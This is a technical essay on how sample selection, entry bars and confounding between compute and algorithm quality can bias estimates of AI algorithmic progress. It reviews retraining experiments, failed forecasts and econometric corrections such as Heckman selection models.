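Whitfill checked the theorem on simulated losses, using the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' data. The simulations set the true exponent at 0.37 and true progress at 45% a year (g = 0.45), about half the rate Ho and colleagues had found for data. Quality followed a normal distribution whose standard deviation was half the average model's accumulated progress since the reference year. Whitfill varied the correlation between quality and log data from −1 to 1 and ran 1,000 simulations at each value.

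With a correlation of 0.5, the regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year, a doubling time of 50 months. With a correlation of −0.5, it estimated 93% a year, a doubling time of 9 months. The true doubling time was 18.5 months. Whitfill warns against taking the exact figures too seriously, because they depend on the assumed spread in quality. A wider spread makes r larger at the same correlation.

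Whitfill does not report how fast the datasets in the sample grew, but we can infer it from the two results. If r has the same size and opposite signs in the two cases, the formula gives r ≈ ±0.25 and h ≈ 0.95. Datasets therefore grew about 2.6-fold a year, which matters for the claim that progress is overstated ninefold.

### Which sign is likelier

Whitfill gives an economic argument for each sign of r. The companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, since strong data engineering tends to go with strong research, and that would make r positive. But good methods also reduce the need for data. If Anthropic could beat xAI's best model with far less data, and only cared about having the leading product, it would have no reason to use more, and r would be negative.

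The value of r depends largely on what developers are aiming for. If they all trained until they reached the same score, those with worse methods would use just enough extra data to compensate. Then r would be −1, the fitted exponent would be zero, and the sample would contain no information about the rate of progress. If developers instead spend more when they expect a higher return, good methods could attract larger budgets.

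Mertens and colleagues found that all ten major developers were more efficient than developers they classed as small based on their models' average compute. Several of these estimates are imprecise enough to be consistent with no advantage, but the results suggest a positive r in samples that mix large companies with small groups.

But efficiency was negatively related to average model size. Developers whose models used ten times as much compute had an efficiency multiple 6.6 points lower, though this estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant. So the sign of this relationship may differ between a dataset with many academic models and one limited to the richest companies.

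An analyst cannot settle the question by checking whether the regression's residuals are correlated with compute, because ordinary least squares makes that correlation zero whatever the true value of r. Mertens and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating the effect of compute from models by the same developer in the same period. Their developer comparisons would still be wrong if a company gave its better methods larger or smaller training runs.

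*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains a real example of a fit that attributes gains from better methods to compute. When Ho and colleagues used all models instead of the Llama families, their estimate of the capability gained per log unit of compute rose from 0.168 to 0.22 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.24). They think algorithmic improvements biased the higher figure upwards. This does not show that r is positive, because the fit across all models left out release dates. Ordinary progress over time would have raised the slope even if quality and compute were unrelated within each year.

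Their regression on both compute and date is closer to Whitfill's setting, and it gave a rate of 20-fold a year. If the true rate were their main estimate of 6-fold and compute grew about fourfold a year, the formula would need an r of about −0.27 to produce the 20-fold figure. But this is weak evidence at best, because the intervals for the two rates overlap heavily and the 6-fold figure describes only the most capable models.

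Errors in recorded compute also make r look negative, because a model whose compute is overstated appears to have poor methods. Random errors with a standard deviation one-third that of recorded log compute around its trend would alone contribute −0.11 to r. GPT-4.5 may be an example. In the analysis by Mertens and colleagues, its efficiency relative to OpenAI's other models was roughly 40 times lower than that of Llama 2 70B relative to Meta's. GPT-4.5 may really have been inefficient, but its compute figure is an outside estimate and could be too high.

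### How much a modest relation matters

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

g = fitted rate + (fitted rate + h)r

The same algebra works for compute if we treat it as a single input. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, or 1.41 in log units. Given that growth rate and Ho and colleagues' doubling time of 8.4 months, the true doubling time would be 5.7 months if r were 0.2 and 16.3 months if r were −0.2. The 16.3-month figure is outside Ho and colleagues' published interval.

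A modest correlation between quality and compute is enough to produce an r of that size. r equals this correlation, after removing the time trend in compute, multiplied by the standard deviation of quality and divided by that of compute. In Mertens and colleagues' data, models at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.95 orders of magnitude. The spread in model efficiency was about 0.63 orders of magnitude. With those spreads, a correlation of 0.3 gives an r of 0.2. Both spreads are rough stand-ins, since the first includes some growth over time and the second comes from regression residuals.

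### Is progress overstated ninefold?

Whitfill also makes a first attempt to estimate the size of the error. The exponent is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed and vary the amount of data, and developers' choices cannot bias this estimate. Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04, with a 95% interval of 0.023 to 0.062. Dividing their date coefficient of 0.036 by 0.37 instead of 0.04 reduces estimated progress in data efficiency from 0.9 a year to about 0.1. The doubling time would then be seven years instead of nine months, and the published rate would be about nine times too high.

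In the February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and repeated the ninefold figure. Whitfill was more cautious, calling it very much a first-pass argument and noting that the exponents could differ for many reasons besides selection.

The ninefold figure in fact conflicts with Whitfill's own formula, although Whitfill's note does not make the following check. The first-pass calculation corrects the exponent but leaves the date coefficient alone, whereas selection changes both. If selection explains the whole gap, then 1 + r = 0.04/0.37, so r is about −0.89 and

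fitted rate = 9.25g + 8.25h

The fitted rate overstates progress by a factor of 9.25 only if datasets did not grow (h = 0). Setting the fitted rate to 0.9 gives g = (0.9 − 8.25h)/9.25, so g is negative if h exceeds about 0.11, which corresponds to datasets growing about 12% a year.

Datasets grew much faster than that. The simulation results imply an h of about 0.95. The 4.1-fold annual growth in compute also suggests a high h, which would be about 0.7 if data and parameters contributed equally. If h is 0.95 and selection explains the whole gap, methods would have become half as data-efficient every 11 months. That is not credible, so other causes must explain much of the gap.

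| r | True exponent, if the fitted one is 0.04 | True progress per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.033 | 1.27 | 6.5 months |
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.90 | 9.2 months |
| −0.2 | 0.050 | 0.53 | 16 months |
| −0.4 | 0.067 | 0.16 | 52 months |
| −0.49 | 0.078 | about 0 | no progress |
| −0.89 | 0.37 | −0.75 | efficiency halves every 11 months |

If methods did not get worse over the decade, r was no lower than about −0.49, and selection cut the exponent by at most half. This limit is approximate because the check ignores parameters and treats uncertain coefficients as exact. It still allows a serious error, since an r of −0.2 explains little of the exponent gap but lowers progress from 0.90 to 0.53 a year.

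### Other reasons for the small exponent

Ho and colleagues had already noticed that their exponents were low. They discuss the gap in terms of compute, C, with loss falling roughly as C to the power −1/20. Kaplan and colleagues found almost the same exponent, 0.048, in 2020, while Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla work implied about 0.3. Kaplan's figure came from controlled training runs, so a small exponent can arise without any selection by developers.

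Ho and colleagues think the range of their data explains the difference. The Kaplan and Chinchilla curves diverge below about 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and above 10²² FLOP, but have similar slopes in between. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the two laws are hard to tell apart.

Curves with such different exponents can have similar slopes because the Chinchilla formula includes irreducible loss and its exponents apply only to the rest. If the data term makes up one-tenth of a model's total loss, an exponent of 0.37 on that term lowers the total at a rate of only 0.037, close to Ho and colleagues' 0.04. They doubted that leaving out irreducible loss explained the gap between the exponents, because including it barely changed their estimates. But their data allow only a poor estimate of irreducible loss, so this test is not conclusive.

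Mixing architectures could also lower the exponent. Of the 230 models in one of their analyses, 103 were transformers and 127 were mostly older recurrent networks, which may gain less from scale. A pooled exponent would then fall between those of the two groups. But if the transformers had an exponent of 0.37 and the others gained nothing from data, a simple average over the models would be about 0.17, so this cannot explain the whole gap either.

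Improvements that favour large training runs could also distort the exponent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. The share of progress that the regression attributes to compute rather than time would then depend on how large the models in the sample were.

The data do not settle whether the effect of compute changed over time. Ho and colleagues tried three versions with other kinds of scaling exponents, including exponents that changed over time, and these predicted held-out models almost as well as their main version. Mertens and colleagues let the effect of compute differ between periods. Their estimate rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and then 0.80, but the increases were not statistically significant.

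### A fixed entry bar

By selecting which models to include, dataset builders can create a relation between quality and compute even if developers did not. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) gives the example of a sample of people who earn less than $15,000. Highly educated people enter it only if they earn unusually little for their education, so education appears to raise income less than it does. For the same reason, SAT scores seem to predict little among students at a given college, although they predict graduation well once researchers account for who applied and got in.

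An entry bar excludes the lowest-performing AI models. A model trained with little compute clears the bar only if its algorithms are unusually good, while one trained with a lot of compute can clear it with ordinary algorithms. Algorithm quality therefore falls as compute rises among the recorded models, so the regression underestimates the effect of compute.

Winship and Mare explain that selecting a sample only on a measured input causes no bias if the equation is correct. Epoch AI's cost criterion for notable models selects in roughly this way, but its performance criterion does not.

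Measure performance in effective-compute units, so that y = x + gt + ε, where x is log compute. Suppose the dataset admits only models with y above a fixed level. If compute, date and quality are all normally distributed, the bar shrinks every coefficient towards zero, a result that Winship and Mare attribute partly to Goldberger's *Linear regression after selection* (1981). Each coefficient shrinks by the same factor, which can be called s:

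s = θ / (1 − (1 − θ)R²)

Here θ is the variance of performance among admitted models divided by the variance among all models. Compute and date explain a share R² of the variance among all models. For instance, if the bar admits the better half of models, θ is 0.36, and with an R² of 0.86, s is 0.8.

The fitted effect of compute is s instead of 1, and the fitted effect of time is sg instead of g. Their ratio is still g, so the doubling time is correct. If an analyst took the effect of compute from experiments instead, the effect of time would still be too small, but no matching error would cancel it, and progress would look too slow.

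The exact cancellation depends on normal distributions, but release dates are not normally distributed. Most datasets have fewer models further back in time and stop abruptly at the present. Winship and Mare note that, in general, selection can bias coefficients in either direction, so the result is more useful as a benchmark than as a guarantee.

Even a strict selection threshold could not explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.37. With an R² of 0.9, the threshold would have to remove almost 99% of the variance in performance, but Ho and colleagues' models span more than eight orders of magnitude in compute.

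### A rising entry bar

Many bars rise over time, because a score that once made a model notable becomes ordinary. Let the bar rise by q a year in effective-compute units. To find the effect, subtract qt from every model's performance. The bar is now fixed, so the regression gives coefficients of s for compute and s(g − q) for time. Adding qt back raises the time coefficient to s(g − q) + q, and dividing by s gives

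fitted rate = g + q(1/s − 1)

Suppose efficiency truly doubles once a year, the bar rises by three doublings of effective compute a year, and s is 0.8. The fitted rate is then 1 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.75 doublings a year, so the doubling time appears to be 6.9 months instead of 12. A falling bar, which admits weaker and weaker models as coverage broadens, makes the doubling time appear longer than it is.

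| Shrinkage factor s | Bar falls by one doubling a year | Fixed bar | Bar rises by one doubling a year | Bar rises by three doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.5 months | 12 months | 10.8 months | 9.0 months |
| 0.8 | 16 months | 12 months | 9.6 months | 6.9 months |
| 0.6 | 36 months | 12 months | 7.2 months | 4.0 months |

A bar that rises by three doublings a year is realistic for a dataset that follows the state of the art, because effective compute grows at that rate if compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency doubles. Selection is then constant over time, so an analyst who knew the true effect of compute would get the right doubling time. The all-model fit gives the wrong one because, among models from the same year, the bar still makes algorithm quality fall as compute rises. This is Whitfill's case of a negative r, and the two formulas are identical, with s = 1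 + r and q = g + h.

Few datasets have a sharp cutoff. More often, better models are just more likely to be included, which Winship and Mare call incidental selection. With normal distributions, the coefficients still all shrink by the same factor, but less than they would under an equally selective sharp cutoff.

An analyst can look for a publication bar by plotting the weakest recorded models of each year. Many models just above the lower edge and almost none below it would be better evidence of a bar than a rising edge alone, which ordinary improvement could also produce. Converting the edge's rise into effective compute requires a scaling exponent from outside the dataset, because the bar lowers the exponent estimated from the dataset itself.

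## Testing an estimate with experiments and later models

Researchers can test an estimate by retraining old and new methods side by side, or by forecasting what future models will achieve and waiting for the results. Refitting historical data is not enough, because it cannot recover a model that nobody recorded.

### What retraining removes and what it leaves

The developers of the models in a historical dataset each chose how much compute to use and which results to publish. In an experiment, researchers instead train every method at comparable compute budgets on the same text and measure the results in the same way. Compute then doesn't vary with algorithm quality, so r, the relation between the two in Whitfill's formula, is zero by design. The researchers also see every run, including the failures.

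Researchers who run experiments must choose which innovations to test, and they mostly choose those that became popular. This leaves out trade secrets and forgotten ideas, so their estimate of the total gain may be too low. They also choose which older method to use as a baseline and how carefully to tune it. A well-tuned baseline shows what an old design could have achieved, whereas a historical trend starts from the models people actually trained. If early researchers tuned their models badly, an experiment with a well-tuned baseline should find less progress than the trend, even if both are measured correctly.

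### Testing one component at a time

In the revised version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues began with a 3.6-million-parameter transformer and changed one component at a time. They tried several learning rates for each variant and compared how much compute the variants needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
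| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalising values before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimizer | Plain gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Cosine or linear learning-rate schedule | Inverse square-root schedule | under 1.05× |

They then compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but the measured improvement was 7.9-fold.

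Removing one component from a modern transformer can exaggerate how much that component contributed historically. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the original car because the other parts don't suit it. The choice of baseline therefore affects the result even when every run is fair.

The size of the shortfall also depends on how the gain is measured. For four of the changes to the transformer, multiplying their separate gains predicts a 3.55-fold gain. Curves fitted across model sizes show only 1.33-fold, while individual training runs show 2.7-fold, which is much closer to the prediction. For the full comparison with the LSTM, however, the prediction is 21.7-fold, and individual runs fall further short of it (5.9-fold) than the fitted curves do (7.9-fold).

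Some innovations were hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. These were about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token), 3-fold for better datasets, and 1.6-fold for better tokenizers (which split text into tokens). Multiplying these by the measured 7.9-fold gives a total of about 76-fold. The historical estimate of 22,000-fold is about 290 times as large.

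### Why the total grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues next tested whether this difference could come from scale by training LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million. After they subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9, the remaining loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for a transformer with older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Moving from LSTMs to transformers changed the exponent much more than adding the newer components did. Over the range of losses they compared, the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

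They extrapolated these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and multiplied three gains:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,360

The 352-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer, and the 3.7-fold gain from switching from Kaplan and colleagues' balance between model size and data to the Chinchilla balance. Together, these gains account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The last factor covers mixture-of-experts designs and the other changes, whose gains were assumed not to depend on scale.

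The 3.7-fold gain is a calculation that assumes developers followed the Kaplan recipe before switching to Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which recipe many developers used.

The 352-fold estimate depends on a long extrapolation. Anson Ho, who reviewed an earlier version of the work for Epoch AI, criticised it for extending results from small experiments by about five orders of magnitude. The LSTM results are extended even further, to about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM run. On the fitted curves, an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ FLOP to match an early transformer trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and the Chinchilla balance of parameters and data.

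The estimated efficiency gain also depends on which model's compute is held fixed. An LSTM needs about 1,300 times as much compute to match that transformer. But the same curves imply that the transformer could match an LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP using roughly 1/230 of the compute. Both are reasonable definitions of an efficiency gain, so a single number means little unless the researcher states which one was used.

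### Tuning the baseline

Dropout shows how much the LSTM's results depend on its training settings. This technique, which Melis and colleagues had recommended, randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorising the data. With their settings, a small LSTM in the new experiments had a loss of 6.5, compared with 5.9 without dropout. On the fitted LSTM curve, the same reduction in loss would take roughly eight times as much compute.

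Gundlach and colleagues had good reason to remove dropout, because memorisation was less of a problem on their large collection of web text. But a team that copied the 2017 recipe exactly might have estimated a much larger gain from the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues also compared LSTMs with one and two layers and used the better design. They left out later variants of the LSTM, which may have scaled differently.

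They tuned the learning rate separately for each type of model, but did not search all the other settings at every size. The transformer's exponent of 0.093 falls within another group's range of 0.092 to 0.106. They found very little research on how LSTMs scale, so they could not check the LSTM's exponent in the same way. A better search of the settings could make the LSTM's curve steeper, which would shrink the gain extrapolated to 2023.

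The total is very sensitive to this exponent. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Changing the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed gave a range of 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold. The second test is too severe because it also changes the predicted losses at scales where they had actual results.

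### Converting compute into time

These experiments measure how efficiency changes with compute, but calculating a doubling time also requires dates. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, following the trend among notable models. On that assumption, their total efficiency gain works out to about 2.1-fold a year between 2012 and 2023, or a doubling time of 11 months.

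The notable models are a selected sample, so selection again affects the estimate. Following only the best-performing model at each date gives a steeper compute trend, and so a faster rate of algorithmic progress from the same experiments. Relative to an LSTM, the efficiency of modern transformers grows by about 63% a year if compute grows 4.1-fold a year. If compute grew fivefold a year, the same relation would give about 75%.

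None of that yearly growth requires a new invention. Under the paper's assumptions, a mixture-of-experts transformer has a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, so the advantage doesn't grow from year to year. A forecaster who expects compute budgets to stop growing should not extend the 63% trend.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) gives an example using the paper's earlier estimates. When compute grew as it did historically, efficiency doubled about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it doubled about every 13 months, and almost all of that gain came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

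### What the gap to 22,000-fold shows

The historical estimate of 22,000-fold is about 6.5 times the reconstructed total of 3,360-fold. Other plausible assumptions change the reconstruction by at least as much, so this factor is not a measurement of selection bias.

| Change to the reconstruction | Total gain |
|---|---|
| As published | 3,360× |
| Difference between exponents 25% smaller | 485× |
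| Difference between exponents 25% larger | 35,860× |
| Mixture-of-experts gain of 7× instead of 2× | about 11,800× |
| Mixture-of-experts gain of 20× instead of 2× | about 33,600× |
| Adding 3× for data and 1.68× for tokenizers | about 16,900× |

The combined gains in the last three rows were calculated by simple multiplication, which may exaggerate them. The larger mixture-of-experts figures come from two studies cited by Forethought. The studies estimated a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰ FLOP, and both found that the advantage grows with compute. But these designs can help explain the historical trend only if enough models in the historical dataset used them.

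Gundlach and colleagues included better data and tokenizers in their small-scale total of 76-fold, but left them out of the 3,360-fold total because the estimates were so uncertain. Adding them would close most of the gap. Innovations that nobody tested could also account for some of it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) argues that methods for handling longer texts were probably very important, but doesn't estimate their contribution.

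Selection could also account for the whole gap. Given the spread Mertens and colleagues found, an error of about 6.5-fold would arise if the earliest recorded models were typical of their year and the latest were at the 90th percentile. But coverage of language models has broadened, which may have pushed the error in the opposite direction.

Even the size of the gap depends on which dates are used. Gundlach and colleagues compare their result with 22,000-fold progress over 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues gave that figure for 2014 to 2023. The gap calculated from Ho and colleagues' doubling time ranges from about 2-fold to 16-fold, depending on whether the period is counted as nine years or eleven.

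Scale cannot easily explain all recent progress either. In the review for Epoch AI, Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data played a larger role. The experiments make scale a credible explanation for much of the historical trend, but they do not rule out a serious selection error.

### Retraining methods from 2019 to 2025

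Beren argued in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. In September 2026, Patel and Han tested this claim in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by retraining models with recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. They chose one recipe and one collection for each year, starting with GPT-2 and OpenWebText and ending with OLMo-2 and UltraFineWeb.

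Every run used the same tokenizer and context length, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Patel and Han compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of on loss, because the training text varied. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12-fold gain and better model recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Multiplying these figures gives 44-fold, but changing both together gave a gain of only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so multiplication overstates the joint gain almost threefold. Patel and Han considered the two kinds of improvement mostly independent because the sum of a data effect and a model effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. That result does not imply that the compute savings from the two improvements multiply.

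The joint rate implies a doubling time of about 18 months and is just inside the interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year that Ho gave when restating the 2024 estimate. Patel and Han caution that their models may be too small to benefit from some innovations, especially those that stabilize large training runs or help with longer texts.

The results also depended on which recipes and collections were chosen. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, patents and computer code, performed much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suggest that much of the Pile's content helped little on these benchmarks, which are mostly multiple-choice questions. A researcher whose study ended with the Pile could have concluded that training data had got worse. Tests of coding ability might have given a different result.

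Tuning differed across the years. For OLMo-2, Patel and Han used the learning rate its developers had published for small models, but for the older recipes they had to estimate good rates from a limited set of tests. They checked that the rates were close to optimal at one compute budget, but did not search all the other settings. They warn that the true uncertainty in the gains from model recipes is larger than their error bars.

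The 12-fold data gain may also not hold for the largest models. Forethought cites a study that found that filtering the training text helps at small scale but becomes harmful with enough compute. Patel and Han similarly argue that a large model can absorb more low-quality text and may benefit more from extra data.

A comparison of training costs gives a broadly similar result. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, a recent model that cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. The post suggests that this 600-fold reduction could come from cheaper hardware (6-fold), better use of that hardware (2.5-fold), better learning methods (5-fold) and better data (8-fold). Only the last two reduce the number of training operations. Together they give a 40-fold reduction in seven years,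 or a doubling time of about 16 months. But the split is a rough guess, and nanochat is a single model chosen for its low cost.

### Two forecasts for September 2026

A forecast tests an estimate on models that did not yet exist, so the analyst could not have adjusted the method to fit them. Selection still affects which new models enter the data. If that selection stays the same, a biased sample can produce an accurate forecast for the next models added to it.

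Scher's December 2025 post included a forecast of this kind. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on September 29, 2025, had scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. Scher and Shah predicted the lowest training compute of any model scoring 65 one year later.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Central fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
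| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20-fold |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13-fold |

Shah accepted Scher's data without checking them and did not consider the forecast equivalent to a bet. Shah also expected the measure to overstate progress, partly because developers might train later models to do well on the benchmarks.

The forecasts cannot be resolved as written, because the index changed. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, the best models scored 73 on the old version but no more than 50 on version 4.0, released in January 2026. After further changes, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 63 in August. It introduced version 4.3 on September 7, three weeks before the forecast date. A score of 65 on that version would have required a much more capable model than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

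The changes continued after the forecast date. In October, Artificial Analysis launched version 5, which added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. The leading model scored 58. Comparing that score with the 65.9 from 2025 would make AI seem to have become less capable, but the tests had become harder.

An analyst could try to fix this by finding the old model's score on a newer version of the index. Design for Online's *DeepSeek* page, which republishes Artificial Analysis data, lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp at 32.9 but does not give the version. A score of about 33 might therefore be a better target on some 2026 versions, but the analyst cannot use it to settle the forecast without knowing which ones.

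Training compute is also missing for Qwen 3.8 27B, an obvious candidate. Willison reported in August 2026 that it scored 52, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. A model this small can still take a lot of compute to train if it is trained on many tokens. If it uses all 27 billion parameters for each token and its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta did with Llama 3, it took about 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Matching Scher's central forecast would have limited its training to about 1.2 trillion tokens.

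Other scales avoid the problem of changing versions but still lack the compute figures. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page gives the model a score of 144 on its capabilities index and ranks it 100th of 242 models, down from 10th of 142 at its release. The page does not list the compute used by the many models that now match or exceed it. In October, Artificial Analysis introduced a Progress Index to track capability on one continuous scale. Its *AI Trends* page follows price, cost and speed at fixed levels of that index, but not training compute. An analyst could combine one of these scales with separate compute estimates, but could favour either forecast by choosing the scale after seeing the results.

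Even a clear result might not have shown which forecast was more accurate, because any result between 6 × 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have been consistent with both. If efficiency had grown only threefold in the year, the least compute would have been about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is outside Shah's interval but inside Scher's, even though Scher's post argued that progress was much faster than that.

A more useful forecast would name a reference model, a fixed set of tests and a source for the compute estimates. For example, Scher and Shah could have predicted the least compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the ten tests in the 2025 index. Anyone who kept those tests could then have run them on new models, whatever happened to the published index.

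## Correcting for selection and reporting a range

Analysts can prevent some selection by planning how they collect data. To correct for the rest, they need extra information, such as several sizes of the same model, records of the models left out, or an outside event that changed some developers' budgets. Each correction depends on an assumption that AI data may violate, so analysts should report a range of estimates.

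### Planning the sample

The analyst should write the inclusion rule before seeing any scores and base it on facts that do not depend on success, such as the venue, the date and the kind of model. One usable rule is "every paper at these three conferences that trained a language model from scratch." A rule such as "important language models" would favor successful models, because people judge importance partly by results.

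If the rule admits too many papers, the analyst can draw a fixed number at random from each venue and year, which stops the most recent years from dominating the fit. The sample will still overrepresent strong results, because conference reviewers reject weak ones.

Analysts can also test models themselves instead of relying on published scores. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* tested about 2,000 open models with the procedure of a public leaderboard that had closed in March 2025. This removed differences in test procedure and the developers' choice of which scores to publish. But the sample consisted mostly of models with many "likes" on a hosting site, plus some recent releases picked by hand, so it still favored popular models. The paper also presents an algorithm that uses each model's size and training compute to choose which models to test.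 It came close to the full result with about 20% of the testing budget.

For each paper, the analyst should log every reported run, mark the baselines, and note how many settings the researchers tried. The log should also include models dropped for missing data, with the reason. For example, Mertens and colleagues' main source listed more than 4,000 models, but their regression used 809 from all sources combined. They could find training data sizes for only 211 base models, which accounted for 770 models on the leaderboard. Most of the sample therefore consists of variants that share a base model, and the log should record which one.

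An analyst can use a second list of models to estimate how complete a dataset is. Suppose the analyst draws 40 models at random from one year's conference papers and finds 24 of them in a curated database. The database then covers about 60% of that year's conference models, give or take 15 percentage points. Repeating this for other years shows whether coverage changed. If the second list also over-represents famous models, the coverage estimate will be too high.

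### Comparing models from one developer

An analyst can estimate the effect of compute without distortion from differences between developers by comparing several sizes of one developer's model. This assumes that the sizes differ only in scale and that the result applies to other developers. The first assumption is often false, because developers train small models on extra data or on the largest model's outputs.

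The choice of model family can greatly change the estimated rate of progress. Ho and colleagues got very different rates from the three Llama families in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* because their estimates of the capability gained per log unit of compute ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. A lower estimate leaves more of the improvement to be explained by better methods. An analyst should report such a spread alongside any average.

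Mertens and colleagues used a broader version of this method, adjusting for each major developer's average advantage. They had to assume this advantage stayed constant from October 2022 to March 2025. The effect of compute also varied with scale. Among major developers, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds of the benchmark score by 1.10 for models with below-median compute and by 0.47 for the rest. An improvement of 0.7 in log-odds is therefore equivalent to using 4.4 times as much compute by the first figure and 32 times by the second.

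The choice of major developers also introduces some selection. Seven of the ten qualified partly because at least one of their models had scored above 30%, and the other three because they had released well-known, high-performing models. The coefficients for the major developers alone imply a shared efficiency gain of about 2.2-fold, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain, compared with 7.5-fold in the full sample.

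### Reweighting and selection models

An analyst who knows each model's chance of inclusion can correct for selection by weighting each model by the inverse of that chance. For example, if a database includes every famous model but only a tenth of the others, each of the others should count ten times. This weighting makes the estimate noisier. With 40 famous models and 10 others, the weighted fit has about as much information as 19 equally weighted models.

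Reweighting assumes that, within each group, the included models resemble the missing ones. This is doubtful if curators mostly notice the better models from obscure developers. Reweighting also cannot correct for a group with no members in the data, such as abandoned training runs.

A selection model allows for unrecorded differences between included and missing cases. The standard version comes from *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1977), a working paper that became a 1979 article in *Econometrica*. Heckman studied 1,735 married women, of whom 812 had worked during the year. A wage regression on those 812 could be wrong if unrecorded traits affected both whether a woman worked and what she earned.

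Heckman first used all 1,735 women to estimate each one's probability of working, from facts such as her education and number of young children. The second step added a correction term to the wage regression:

λ = φ(z)/Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the probability of inclusion under a normal distribution, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at the same point. The correction made little difference to the wage estimates, but the regression for hours worked showed strong evidence of selection.

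λ can be used to estimate quickly how much selection could matter for AI models. If the assumptions hold, the average algorithm quality of the included models exceeds that of all models by ρσλ, where σ is the standard deviation of algorithm quality and ρ is the correlation between algorithm quality and the unrecorded influences on inclusion. λ is 0.80 when half of the models enter the data, 1.40 when a fifth do, and 1.75 when a tenth do.

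A full correction needs records of the excluded models. Heckman calls a sample censored if an analyst can use it to estimate the chance of inclusion, and truncated if not. A database that also lists models without benchmark scores is censored, so the correction could work for those models. For failed runs and secret models, datasets are truncated, and an analyst would have to assume a chance of inclusion.

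The method also works best with a variable that affects whether a model is included but not how well it performs. The closure of a leaderboard may be one such variable, because models released just afterwards lack scores for a reason unrelated to their quality, though other groups may have tested the most popular of them anyway. Without such a variable, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed normal distribution.

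### Finding an outside cause of compute differences

Whitfill suggests looking for what economists call an instrument, something that changes how much compute developers use but not the quality of their algorithms. Whitfill does not name one, but a lottery for time on a public supercomputer would be a good candidate.

Suppose the winners train with four times as much compute as the losers, and their models have 7% lower loss. The scaling exponent is then

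−ln(0.93) / ln(4) ≈ 0.052

The estimate is valid because chance decided which groups got more compute. It applies only to the kinds of groups that enter such lotteries, which may be far smaller than leading companies.

Chip shortages are more common than lotteries but less convincing as instruments, because a company that cannot buy enough chips has a strong reason to improve its algorithms. The shortage may therefore change both compute and quality. If it does, the estimated exponent will be wrong even in a large sample.

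### Frontiers that depend less on single models

Economists who study factories and firms also work with frontiers that depend on a few extreme cases. *Robustness and inference in nonparametric partial-frontier modeling* explains that exceptional output is highly desirable, but that relying on it is risky without knowing whether the measurements are accurate.

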